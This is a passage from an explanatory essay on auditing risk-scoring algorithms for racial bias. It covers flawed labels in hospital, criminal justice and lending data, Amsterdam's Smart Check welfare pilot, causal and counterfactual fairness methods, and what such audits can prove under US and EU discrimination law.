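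Researchers have since looked for ways to catch or correct the problem earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method that identified the least biased label using a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. In *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) studied the formula that adjusts payments for the health of people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Using data on 4.4 million people, they met targets for fair spending on racial and ethnic minorities without worsening the formula's overall fit.

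### Crimes without arrests and loans never made

The hospital could compare its records of cost with its records of illness. Courts have records of arrests but not of crime itself, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that without a record of crime, a feature can push a model's predictions in the wrong direction.

Suppose that half of the residents of two neighbourhoods offend every year and the other half never do. Police arrest 60% of offenders in the first neighbourhood and 20% in the second, and never arrest an innocent person. Among residents with no arrest last year, the figures for this year are:

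| | Heavily policed neighbourhood | Lightly policed neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Will offend | 29% | 44% |
| Will be arrested | 17% | 9% |

A clean record is better evidence of innocence where police catch most offenders. People with clean records in a heavily policed neighbourhood are therefore less likely to offend than those with clean records elsewhere, but a model trained on arrests will give them higher scores. The positive attribution for neighbourhood would accurately describe the model. If more Black people live in that neighbourhood, the feature will also raise their scores relative to those of white people with the same record.

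Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general condition for leaving a feature out. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $Y'$ the recorded label, $Z$ the feature in question and $X$ the other features. If the model's prediction is linear in $Z$, removing $Z$ reduces the mean squared error in predicting $Y$ whenever

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z\mid X)]\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(Y',Z\mid X)]$$

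have opposite signs. In other words, people with the same values of $X$ are more likely to be arrested as $Z$ rises, but less likely to offend, or the reverse. An auditor can estimate the second quantity from the data. The first usually requires an assumption, because nobody observes $Y$.

The researchers faced this limit with data on 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. They trained one model on age and past arrests and another that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. They had to simulate actual offending to compare the models on it. The model without location did better if they assumed that, among people of the same age and record, those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again. It did worse if they assumed those people were sufficiently more likely to offend again. They also cite separate evidence that arrests depend on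 where police go, a Seattle study in which the concentration of police led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing so.

With loans, the recorded outcome may be accurate, but it exists only for applicants the lender approved. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) lists it among the known difficulties with models that support decisions. It can reverse the sign of an attribution. Suppose that half of Black applicants and half of white applicants have strong finances and a 5% risk of default, while the rest have a 15% risk. Loan officers learn from unrecorded interviews which applicants have strong finances. They lend to every white applicant, but only to Black applicants with strong finances.

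The lender's records will then show a default rate of 10% for white borrowers and 5% for Black borrowers. A model trained on those records with race as an input would predict a lower risk for Black applicants. An auditor who looked only at the attributions might conclude that the lender favoured Black applicants, even though the officers had discriminated against them.

### What a lender's profits revealed

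Repayment records can still show whether a lender charged its borrowers the right price. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited an online US lender whose software approves and prices loans without human intervention and without using race or sex. The researchers had the repayment records of 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019, and every feature in the lender's risk model. The lender estimated each borrower's race and sex, mainly from names.

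Their main test comes from the economist Gary Becker. A lender who estimates risk correctly charges riskier borrowers enough extra interest to cover their defaults, so in a competitive market every group should bring in about the same return. A lower return from one group suggests that the lender underestimated its risk and charged it too little. For example, take a lender who makes one-year loans, aims to earn 8%, and loses everything when a borrower defaults:

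| Group | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Interest rate | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | 13.7% | 8% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| C | 10% | 12% | 20% | 5.6% |

Default rates alone would be misleading. Group B defaults twice as often as group A, but the lender priced loans to both groups correctly and undercharged only group C.

Default rates among approved borrowers are no better as a test of whether a lender held two groups to the same standard. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a risk of default below 10%. If half of the approved borrowers in one group have a risk of 2% and half have a risk of 8%, while everyone approved in another group has a risk of 8%, the default rates will be 5% and 8%. The lender used the same cutoff for both groups, but the difference in default rates can make it look more lenient toward the second. Economists call this the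 problem of inframarginality. It arises because the default rate is an average over all approved borrowers, including those well below the cutoff.

Coots and colleagues measured profit by the internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate at which a group's repayments are worth exactly what the lender paid out. The APR in the table is the yearly cost of the loan to the borrower:

| Borrowers | Default rate | Average APR | Yearly return to the lender |
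|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |

Black borrowers paid rates 0.8 percentage points higher than white borrowers on average, but they paid less than other groups relative to how often they defaulted. Hispanic borrowers, for instance, paid about the same rate as Black borrowers and defaulted less. An auditor who used attributions to divide the 0.8-point gap among the features would be explaining a disadvantage for Black borrowers without accounting for defaults.

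Coots and colleagues considered two other explanations. The lender aims for higher returns on riskier loans, so it might have aimed for lower returns from safer groups. But its target returns for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, which makes their low actual returns harder to explain. Black borrowers and men might also have been better at turning down expensive offers. The researchers estimated what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the first offer, and the gaps remained. That estimate used a model of people who borrowed to predict the behaviour of many who did not.

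The most likely cause was error in the risk estimates. The lender withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a replacement on the same features. The replacement underestimated defaults among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated them among women, but was well calibrated for men and for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. When they added race and sex as features, the predictions matched the observed default rates in every group. They also found indirect evidence that the lender's score had the same errors. Among borrowers with the same APR, which should reflect the lender's estimate of risk, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

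The researchers estimated that using a model that includes race and sex, which US law forbids, would lower the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points, raise their average APR by 0.8 points, and raise women's approval rate by 1.5 points. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that race and sex hardly mattered, because adding them raised the AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667.

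Race has a marginal attribution of zero in the first model, which misjudged Black borrowers' risk. In the second, race affects the predictions, which were accurate for every group. The size of race's attribution therefore does not show whether a model is biased. An attribution of zero also does not show which group an error favours. When race was left out, Black patients in the hospital received too little care, while Black borrowers here received relatively cheap loans.

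The profit test can miss discrimination too. A lender who turned away Black applicants at random, then priced the remaining loans fairly, would pass it. Errors in the inferred race of borrowers may also have made the racial differences look smaller than they were. Nobody knows why borrowers with similar records had different risks. Coots and colleagues suggest that some groups may get less help from family and friends when money is short, but they had no data to test this.

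### When race improves a medical prediction

Lenders record the outcome they want to predict, which is default, but doctors often have to work with a poorer substitute. In a later guide, quoted in the economist Charles Manski's *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), Obermeyer and colleagues advised developers to judge the label before the inputs. Race and ZIP code can make an algorithm more accurate if it predicts its "ideal target", but an algorithm that predicts a biased substitute will be biased whatever its inputs.

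The hospital data suggest that using race as an input could help Black patients. They had lower costs than equally sick white patients, so a Black patient with the same past costs as a white patient is probably sicker. A model that predicted illness mainly from past costs would therefore underestimate Black patients' needs unless it also used race. If it did, being Black would raise the predicted need, which would appear as a positive attribution, and the higher prediction would help Black patients get into the programme. The benefit would be smaller if the model also had good records of diagnoses.

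Adding race as an input to a model does not correct a flawed label. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that used age, race and body mass index to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed a patient with diabetes. The model underestimated the risk of having diabetes for every group, but the error was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Unequal access to doctors may partly explain this, because people who rarely see a doctor are less likely to be diagnosed. With that label, race partly predicts whose diabetes is likely to go undiagnosed, and the model predicts a lower risk for those people.

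Removing race can also help Black patients. Doctors judge a lung test by comparing the result with the value expected for a healthy person, and older equations gave a lower expected value for Black people. Suppose a Black patient breathes out 2.3 litres, and a doctor investigates anything below 80% of the expected value. If the equation for Black patients gives an expected value of 2.8 litres, the result is 82% and looks normal. If an equation for everyone gives 3.0 litres, the result is 77% and the doctor investigates.

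In 2023 the main European and American societies for lung medicine endorsed equations that average over racial groups. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) reports estimates that the change has improved the recognition and early diagnosis of lung disease in Black people. A study of US patients listed for lung transplants from 2009 to 2015 found that the change might also improve Black patients' access to transplants. The review also reports warnings that removing race where it is a strong predictor could make disparities worse. To find out whether removing race from a particular model would reduce disparities or worsen them, an auditor has to compare predictions made with and without race against a good measure of health in each group.

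### Comparing effects on the score with effects on the outcome

Attributions can be part of such a comparison. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation*, proposed training two models on the same people and features, including race. One imitates the risk score, and the other predicts the outcome that the score is supposed to predict. The auditor then tests whether a feature contributes equally to both:

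$$C_S(x_j)=C_O(x_j)$$

Here $C_S(x_j)$ is the contribution of feature $j$ to the imitated score and $C_O(x_j)$ is its contribution to the predicted outcome, both on a common scale. Tan and colleagues used models that add up a curve for each feature and a term for some pairs of features, so they could read the contributions directly from the models. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for each difference and treated the difference as evidence of bias if the interval excluded zero.

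They tried the method on 6,172 defendants in ProPublica's COMPAS data. Being Black raised the imitated score more than it raised the predicted chance of reoffending, and being white lowered the score more than it lowered that chance. The number of prior offences had largely the same effect in both models, so a mismatch in scale is unlikely to explain the racial result. Mase and colleagues later found a similar pattern with cohort Shapley.

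This comparison is more informative than a surrogate's race attribution alone. If the questionnaire answers missing from the public data predict reoffending as strongly as they affect COMPAS scores, race will stand in for them in both models and the effect will cancel out in the comparison. The imitation is still rough, with a typical error of 2 points on the ten-point scale. Its suggestion that COMPAS gives unusually low scores to defendants aged 18 and 19 also looks doubtful, because Rudin and colleagues later found that the scores fall with age from the youngest defendants onwards.

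Tan and colleagues also tested whether an imitation can show which features a model uses. The Chicago Police Department had published data with 16 features and stated that its risk model used only eight. The imitation gave almost no weight to the other eight.

The larger problem is that the comparison treats the recorded outcome as correct. Suppose 30% of Black people and 30% of white people offend, but police arrest two thirds of the Black offenders and one third of the white ones. A score that predicts an arrest rate of 20% for Black people and 10% for white people would match the recorded outcomes and pass the test. The hospital software's scores likewise looked roughly fair when compared with costs but not when compared with illness. Tan and colleagues acknowledge the problem by calling the COMPAS outcome data "potentially biased".

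### Thresholds and the people who act on scores

Even with good data and a good label, the effect of a score depends on the threshold. The invented rule's extra point for being Black changes no decisions at a detention threshold of 5, but at a threshold of 3 the court would detain every Black person and only the 20% of white people who have a prior arrest. The attributions for the score are the same at both thresholds.

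People can also overrule a score, or fail to. In Obermeyer's hospital, doctors received information about every patient above the 55th percentile and decided whom to consider for the programme. They could have noticed that many Black patients were sicker than their scores implied. The researchers compared the patients who enrolled with several simulated alternatives:

| How the hospital chooses patients | Black share of those enrolled |
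|---|---|
| Highest predicted costs | 17.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% |

Actual enrolment differed little from random selection among patients with similar scores, and the difference was not statistically significant. Doctors corrected little of the bias, although practical matters such as a patient's clinic and insurance also affected who enrolled.

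### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

A model's effect on different groups can also change when it is applied to new people. Amsterdam's use of Smart Check is unusually well documented, because the city gave journalists the code and ran tests for them on its confidential data. Smart Check scored welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. An investigator could then ask for bank statements, call the applicant to a meeting or visit their home.

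To avoid discrimination, the city's developers gave the model 15 features that did not include gender, nationality or age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). They chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate effects much as Tan's models do, so anyone could see how each feature contributed to a score.

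The training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations, were a weaker point. Lighthouse Reports found in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in the ordinary process. The city also admitted that the label depended on subjective judgement.

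The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts checked the flagged cases without any consequences for the applicants. The figures for the original model, before the city tried to correct it, show how far the verdict depends on the measure:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
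| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

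To correct the model, the developers changed the weights of the training cases. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and they did the reverse for the other cases. When they tested the retrained model, the difference in wrongful flags between the two groups had almost disappeared. But parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew.

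The city then piloted the retrained model on real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August 2023, while the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people for investigation than the city had intended, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

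Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not why the bias changed direction. A change in who applied could have reversed the bias. The features' contributions stay the same when new people apply, but the features may be more or less common in each group. For example, the race-blind rule's gap of 1.6 points would shrink to 0.4 if 50% of Black people and 40% of white people had a prior arrest, instead of 60% and 20%. Investigators may also have judged cases differently once their findings had consequences.

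Chance can't be ruled out either, because Lighthouse Reports gives no margins of error. If the model had wrongly flagged 22% of 800 women and 18% of 800 men, the 4-percentage-point difference would have had a margin of error of about 4 points. Either way, the test before the pilot did not reliably predict the pilot's results.

The city had also planned three human checks, according to the Algorithm Register. One employee would confirm that a flagged application was worth investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide whether to grant the benefit. These checks could stop a mistaken flag from leading to a refusal, but they came after the flag, so they could not correct any imbalance in who received the extra scrutiny.

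Amsterdam ended the Smart Check pilot in November 2023, though some of the people who worked on it had wanted another year to improve it. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, whom it had found in its own tests to be more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

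## Can an audit show that race caused the outcome?

An auditor who can run the invented rule can prove that race affects its output. Changing only the Black defendant's race entry to white lowers the score from 7 to 6. But the defendant may want to make the larger claim that being Black led to the arrest, the high score and detention. Nobody can rerun the defendant's life with a different race, so this claim depends on assumptions about how race, arrests and scores are connected.

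Researchers often confuse the two claims. Sarpong and Commey list three statements that have appeared in applied papers: that a feature caused a prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution, and that one feature matters more than another for the phenomenon itself. They write that no standard attribution method supports any of these without strong assumptions about how the data arose. That is too strict for the first statement, because querying a fixed model can show whether a feature caused its prediction. The second is wrong even for the invented rule, where race has an attribution of 0.5 but switching it changes the score by one point. The third is a claim about the world rather than the model.

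### Why a more accurate model does not help

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a very accurate model, correctly explained, would not reveal how the world works. A researcher can test a model by comparing its predictions with what happened, and can test an explanation by comparing it with the model. Neither test examines how the outcomes came about. The model and its explanation could both pass perfectly even if the model reached the right answers through a different process from the one that produced the outcomes.

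For example, suppose two towns both have the arrest rates of the running example, 60% for Black people and 20% for white people. In the first town, police target Black people. In the second, police target certain neighbourhoods, where more Black families live, and treat everyone there alike. A model that predicts arrests from race would have the same accuracy and attributions in both towns, but changing a person's race would change their chance of arrest only in the first.

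Oh and Jin write about scientific models, but their argument applies equally to models that courts use. They accept that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, provided that something outside the model supports it, such as an established theory or an experiment.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, also argue that explanation tools describe the model, not the world. They think readers confuse the two because researchers use words such as "reasons" and "decision factors", and because companies sell the tools for decisions in fields such as medicine. This is plausible, but their evidence is how people in the field talk, not tests of what readers conclude.

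### Three paths from race to a score

To tell the two towns apart, an auditor has to say what affects what. Researchers do this with a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may affect the second. A small diagram for the running example has four variables: race, the neighbourhood where a person's family lived, arrest record and score. Three kinds of path connect race to the score:

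- The direct path is an arrow from race to the score.
- The indirect path goes from race to the arrest record, and from there to the score.
- The spurious path starts from the link between race and family neighbourhood. The neighbourhood affects the arrest record, which affects the score.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, call this layout the standard fairness model, and use it to divide a group gap among the three kinds of path. The division compares four averages:

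- Black people's average score is 5.4.
- If the rule treated them as white but their records stayed the same, their average would be 4.4.
- If they had been white all along, their average would be somewhere from 2.8 to 4.4 in the stories considered here, depending on how many of them would still have an arrest.
- White people's average score is 2.8.

The direct effect is the drop from 5.4 to 4.4. The indirect effect is any further drop because their records would have been different. The spurious effect is the gap that would remain, which comes from differences that changing race would not remove. In symbols, with $A=1$ for Black people and $A=0$ for white people,

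$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A{=}1]-\mathbb{E}[Y_{0,W_1}\mid A{=}1]}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_{0,W_1}\mid A{=}1]-\mathbb{E}[Y_0\mid A{=}1]}_{\text{indirect}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_0\mid A{=}1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A{=}0]}_{\text{spurious}}$$

where $Y$ is the actual score, $Y_0$ is the score a person would have if they were white, and $Y_{0,W_1}$ is the score if the rule treated them as white but they kept the record they would have as a Black person. The middle terms cancel, so the three effects add up to the gap. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) calls this result the causal explanation formula.

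| Why arrest rates differ | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police target Black people | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Police target neighbourhoods | 1.0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Each accounts for half | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The direct effect is the same in every row because the auditor can calculate it by running the rule on real records with race switched. If a judge made the decisions instead, the auditor would have to compare Black and white defendants with the same recorded facts and assume that no unrecorded fact explained the difference in decisions.

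Estimating the other two effects requires an assumption even when the auditor has the rule, because nobody has seen the records that Black people would have had if they were white. An auditor who knows where each family lived could estimate those records from white people in the same neighbourhoods, but only if race and arrests have no common cause besides neighbourhood. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that the assumptions in a causal diagram lie in the arrows it leaves out, because including an arrow only allows for an effect, while omitting it rules the effect out. They also cite a theorem that data on what happened, however plentiful, are almost never enough to establish what would have happened otherwise.

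### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose a standard for individuals. A prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group:

$$P(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a}=y\mid X=x,A=a)=P(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}=y\mid X=x,A=a)$$

Here $\hat Y$ is the prediction, $X$ is the person's other features, $a$ is their actual group and $a'$ is another group. To check this, the auditor infers unrecorded background facts from the person's record, changes the person's race, and works out how the later features and the prediction would change. A query to the model, by contrast, changes only the race entry.

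With the race term removed, the invented rule is counterfactually fair in the town where police target neighbourhoods, although the gap is still 1.6 points. It is not counterfactually fair in the town where police target Black people, because some Black people there would have no arrest if they were white. In both towns, the race-blind rule fails a stricter standard called causal statistical parity. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that this standard requires the direct, indirect and spurious effects all to be zero.

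A model can also be counterfactually fair while using race. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. Members of one racial group also like red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. Suppose a person's liking for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 for members of the group. An insurer that ignores race will overcharge the group. A linear model that includes race will subtract the extra 1, so each person's price depends only on aggressiveness.

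An auditor who changed the race input in that model would correctly find that race affects the price. But removing race from the model would make the prices unfair. Afroogh and colleagues call a feature like this a suppressor, because it has no statistical relationship with the outcome and the model needs it only to correct another feature.

Claims about one person need more assumptions than claims about averages, as *Fair Enough?* (2023) notes. Suppose an auditor knows that 60% of the Black people in a town have been arrested, and that 20% of the town's Black people would have been arrested if they were white. If everyone in the 20% is also in the 60%, two thirds of the Black people who were arrested would not have been if they were white. If the two groups don't overlap, none of those arrested would have been if they were white. So the chance that a particular Black defendant with an arrest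 would not have been arrested if white is between 67% and 100%. Even an impossible experiment that assigned race at random would not narrow this range. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the equations behind such claims are "in general unfalsifiable" for this kind of reason.

An example in "Counterfactual Fairness" shows how much a causal model may have to assume. The researchers predicted first-year law school grades using a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They believed that race and sex affected students' entrance scores, earlier grades and law school grades, so a fair model could not use the scores or earlier grades directly. Instead, they assumed that each student had an unobserved quantity called knowledge, unrelated to race and sex, and estimated it from the scores and grades. The typical error was 0.929 with this model, compared with 0.873 for a model that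 used everything and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. They tested whether the ordinary models were fair by assuming that their own causal model was true, so the results do not show whether knowledge is really unrelated to race.

*Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) disputes the standard itself. It argues that a prediction can be fair even if a protected attribute affects it through another variable, and gives an example about predicting accident rates. Better causal estimates would not resolve this disagreement, because it is a moral one about which causal paths are acceptable.

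### How the diagram can decide the answer

For the interventional attributions in his COMPAS audit, Watson placed race, age and sex before every other feature. An arrest at 20 can't change the race a person was born with, so this order seems reasonable. But with race first and no common causes in the diagram, the auditor has to count the whole difference in arrest rates as an effect of race. In the running example, race then accounts for 69% of the gap. If the difference comes from the neighbourhood instead, race accounts for 38%, and the population table is consistent with either explanation.

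Researchers have drawn very different diagrams for COMPAS. In Plečko and Bareinboim's diagram, race can affect the score both directly and through juvenile offences, prior offences and the current charge. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) searched for possible diagrams with an algorithm that tests which variables are statistically independent, and narrowed the results with their own assumptions. In their final diagram, race does not affect any other variable and is linked to them only by unrecorded common causes.

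The direct and indirect effects of race were therefore zero before Rho and colleagues estimated anything. African American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to score above 5 (95% interval 23 to 28 points), and the whole difference counted as spurious. By Kusner's standard, COMPAS was fair with regard to race. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* also used causal methods but found racial bias in COMPAS.

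Rho and colleagues describe their estimate as how much more likely a high score would have been if a person had been African American. Their own diagram contradicts this, because in it changing someone's race would not change their score. The 25 points are a difference between different people. That gap is real even though it is called "spurious", and the researchers argue that a spurious effect can be unfair when nobody knows all the common causes.

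Whether an association counts as spurious also depends on whose race the auditor considers. Black families may live in the heavily policed neighbourhoods because landlords elsewhere turned their grandparents away. Changing only the defendant's race would leave the family's address unchanged, so under the diagram the result of that discrimination would count as spurious. Kusner and colleagues address this by treating the causes of a protected attribute as protected too, so if the defendant's race is protected, the mother's race is as well.

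### Whether race can change on its own

All these methods estimate what would happen if race changed. According to *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), counterfactual fairness requires imagining a single change to an individual while everything else stays the same. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that imagining such a change to race or sex is a conceptual mistake.

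Hu and Kohler-Hausmann challenge an assumption called modularity, under which each arrow in a causal diagram stands for a separate mechanism that could change without altering the others. Researchers need this assumption to separate direct from indirect effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that some supposed effects of race or sex are part of what race or sex is, a relation they call constitutive. The parts that constitute a thing exist together with it, whereas a cause comes before its effect. For example, two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule rather than cause it, and removing a hydrogen atom leaves something that isn't water.

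Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the point with Catholicism. A researcher might draw arrows from "Catholic" to Sunday Mass and to belief in the resurrection of Christ. Modularity implies that every Catholic could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue without changing what being Catholic means or its other effects. They think this is absurd, because such practices help make Catholicism what it is.

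Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply their argument to a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. This overall gap arose because more women applied to the most competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. The usual causal analysis separates a direct effect of sex on admission, which would be discrimination, from an indirect effect through the choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association between men and mathematics is part of what sex means as a social status. An effect of sex apart from such associations would be the effect of "sex-on-its-own", a bodily trait without social meaning. They argue that this social meaning makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong, and not just an irrational reaction to someone's body.

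The same argument applies to race in the running example. If being a target of the police is part of what it means to be Black in a town, a Black person whom the police treat exactly like a white person no longer has the same social status as other Black people there. Comparing Black and white people with identical records would remove part of the difference the auditor wanted to study.

### What an auditor can still vary

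Whatever race is, a computer stores it as an entry that an auditor can change without changing the other entries. The program has the modularity that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say society lacks. Their objection therefore does not apply to the finding that switching race lowers the defendant's score from 7 to 6.

An experimenter can also change how people perceive an applicant's race. In a typical study, researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in the name. Kusner and colleagues interpret this as an intervention on one aspect of race, "race perception". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say most interpretations of these studies contain the same mistake as causal diagrams, since employers respond to everything a name means to them. That is a good reason to describe the result carefully, especially as a name can also suggest social class, but it doesn't change the finding that employers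 responded differently when the name changed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also accept that someone could tell a decision-maker about a Catholic who never attends Mass and observe what happens. They object to treating the result as the effect of Catholicism with Mass removed.

These experiments cover only one decision, so they can't show how race shaped the qualifications listed in an application or the arrests listed in a criminal record.

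Causal estimates can also guide policy even if people haven't settled what race is. Suppose the town with biased police ended a practice that accounts for a third of Black people's arrest records. The share of Black people with a prior arrest would fall from 60% to 40%, and the gap under the race-blind rule would fall from 1.6 points to 0.8. A city council would need evidence about the practice's effect, but wouldn't have to imagine anyone changing race. Kusner and colleagues similarly treat "changing race" as shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. They consider it "counterproductive" to say that race can't be a cause.

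The objection is strongest against dividing the 1.6 points into indirect and spurious effects, since that requires supposing what a Black person's whole history would have been if they had been white. It also undermines concluding from a direct effect of zero that nobody discriminated. But it applies only when a feature is part of what race means, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give no test for that. An auditor could accept that heavy policing is part of being Black in a certain town and still treat a parking fine as a separate event.

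They propose that researchers still draw diagrams, but of the practices and beliefs that constitute a social group, so that people can debate which ways of acting on them are wrong.

### Explanations in terms of social structure

Another approach explains a group's outcomes by the rules and institutions around its members. *Beyond Model Interpretability* takes an example from Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. Her thoughtful exam doesn't fully explain her grade, because under another system several students could have had an A for equally thoughtful work. She got the A because hers was the best exam and the teacher allowed only one. Similarly, at the hospital that chose patients above the 97th percentile, a patient's selection depended on everyone else's scores as well as their own.

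The paper also describes an invented hiring model that favours men for senior jobs. An attribution shows that a man's ten years of leadership added 0.4 to his score, while a woman's seven years added 0.2. The model also takes off 0.1 for each year of a career gap longer than six months. Such gaps average 2.5 years for the 40% of women who have them and one year for the 10% of men who do, so the average penalty is 0.10 for women and 0.01 for men. An auditor could calculate this from the model and the applicants' records. The structural explanation also includes society's expectation that women do most of the childcare, which leads them to take more career breaks, and the company's past hiring, which favoured men and produced training data in which 85% of the executives were men.

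This kind of explanation suggests different remedies. The company could limit the credit for continuous experience, or have a person review candidates whom the model marked down for a career gap. The explanation also avoids the problem of imagining one person's race or sex changed while the rest of society stays the same.

Structural explanations still make causal claims, which can be wrong. The paper acknowledges that these explanations require sociological expertise and are not always useful. In the hospital case, Obermeyer and colleagues had good evidence that unequal spending produced the biased scores, but not good evidence of how much each possible cause contributed to the difference in spending. Poverty and discrimination by doctors, for instance, would call for different remedies.

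## What can such an audit prove in law?

A claimant who alleges discrimination has to prove particular facts, which depend on the kind of discrimination, and a feature attribution bears on only some of them. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes the two kinds in American law. Disparate treatment is intentionally treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral disproportionately affects one group. Most claims against automated systems allege disparate impact, because it is difficult to ascribe intent to a model.

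The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 uses a similar pair of terms. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking rule that puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

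### Proving intent

An auditor who can run a model can show whether race changes its scores. If it does, that is strong evidence of disparate treatment. Cen and colleagues note that some people would apply a disparate treatment claim to any model that uses a protected characteristic as an input. Greater accuracy does not excuse the use of race. In the lending audit by Coots and colleagues, adding race and sex made the predictions more accurate, but a US lender could not legally use that model.

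In an individual case, switching the person's race in the model is more useful than an attribution because it shows whether the decision would have changed. That can affect what a worker wins under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. An employer is liable if race was a motivating factor in a decision, but the worker gets no damages if the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway.

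Intent is harder to prove when race is not an input. Suppose two companies sell the race-blind rule. One chose prior arrests because they predict reoffending, and the other because it wanted courts to detain more Black people. The attributions would be identical, although only the second company intended to discriminate. To tell them apart, a claimant would need emails, testimony, or evidence that the company turned down an equally accurate feature with a smaller racial gap.

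Direct discrimination in Europe can include the use of proxies, and it does not require a hostile motive. In the *CHEZ* case (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district but not elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most of the residents.

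Watson's defendant, who was deciding whether to sue over a COMPAS score, would probably have to prove intent to discriminate. The US Constitution's equal protection guarantee forbids only purposeful discrimination by the government. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a Black man's death sentence despite a statistical study that found racial disparities in Georgia's capital sentencing, because the study did not prove that anyone had acted with a discriminatory purpose in his case. Watson's audit would face the same objection, and it also describes a surrogate instead of COMPAS itself.

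### Proving disparate impact

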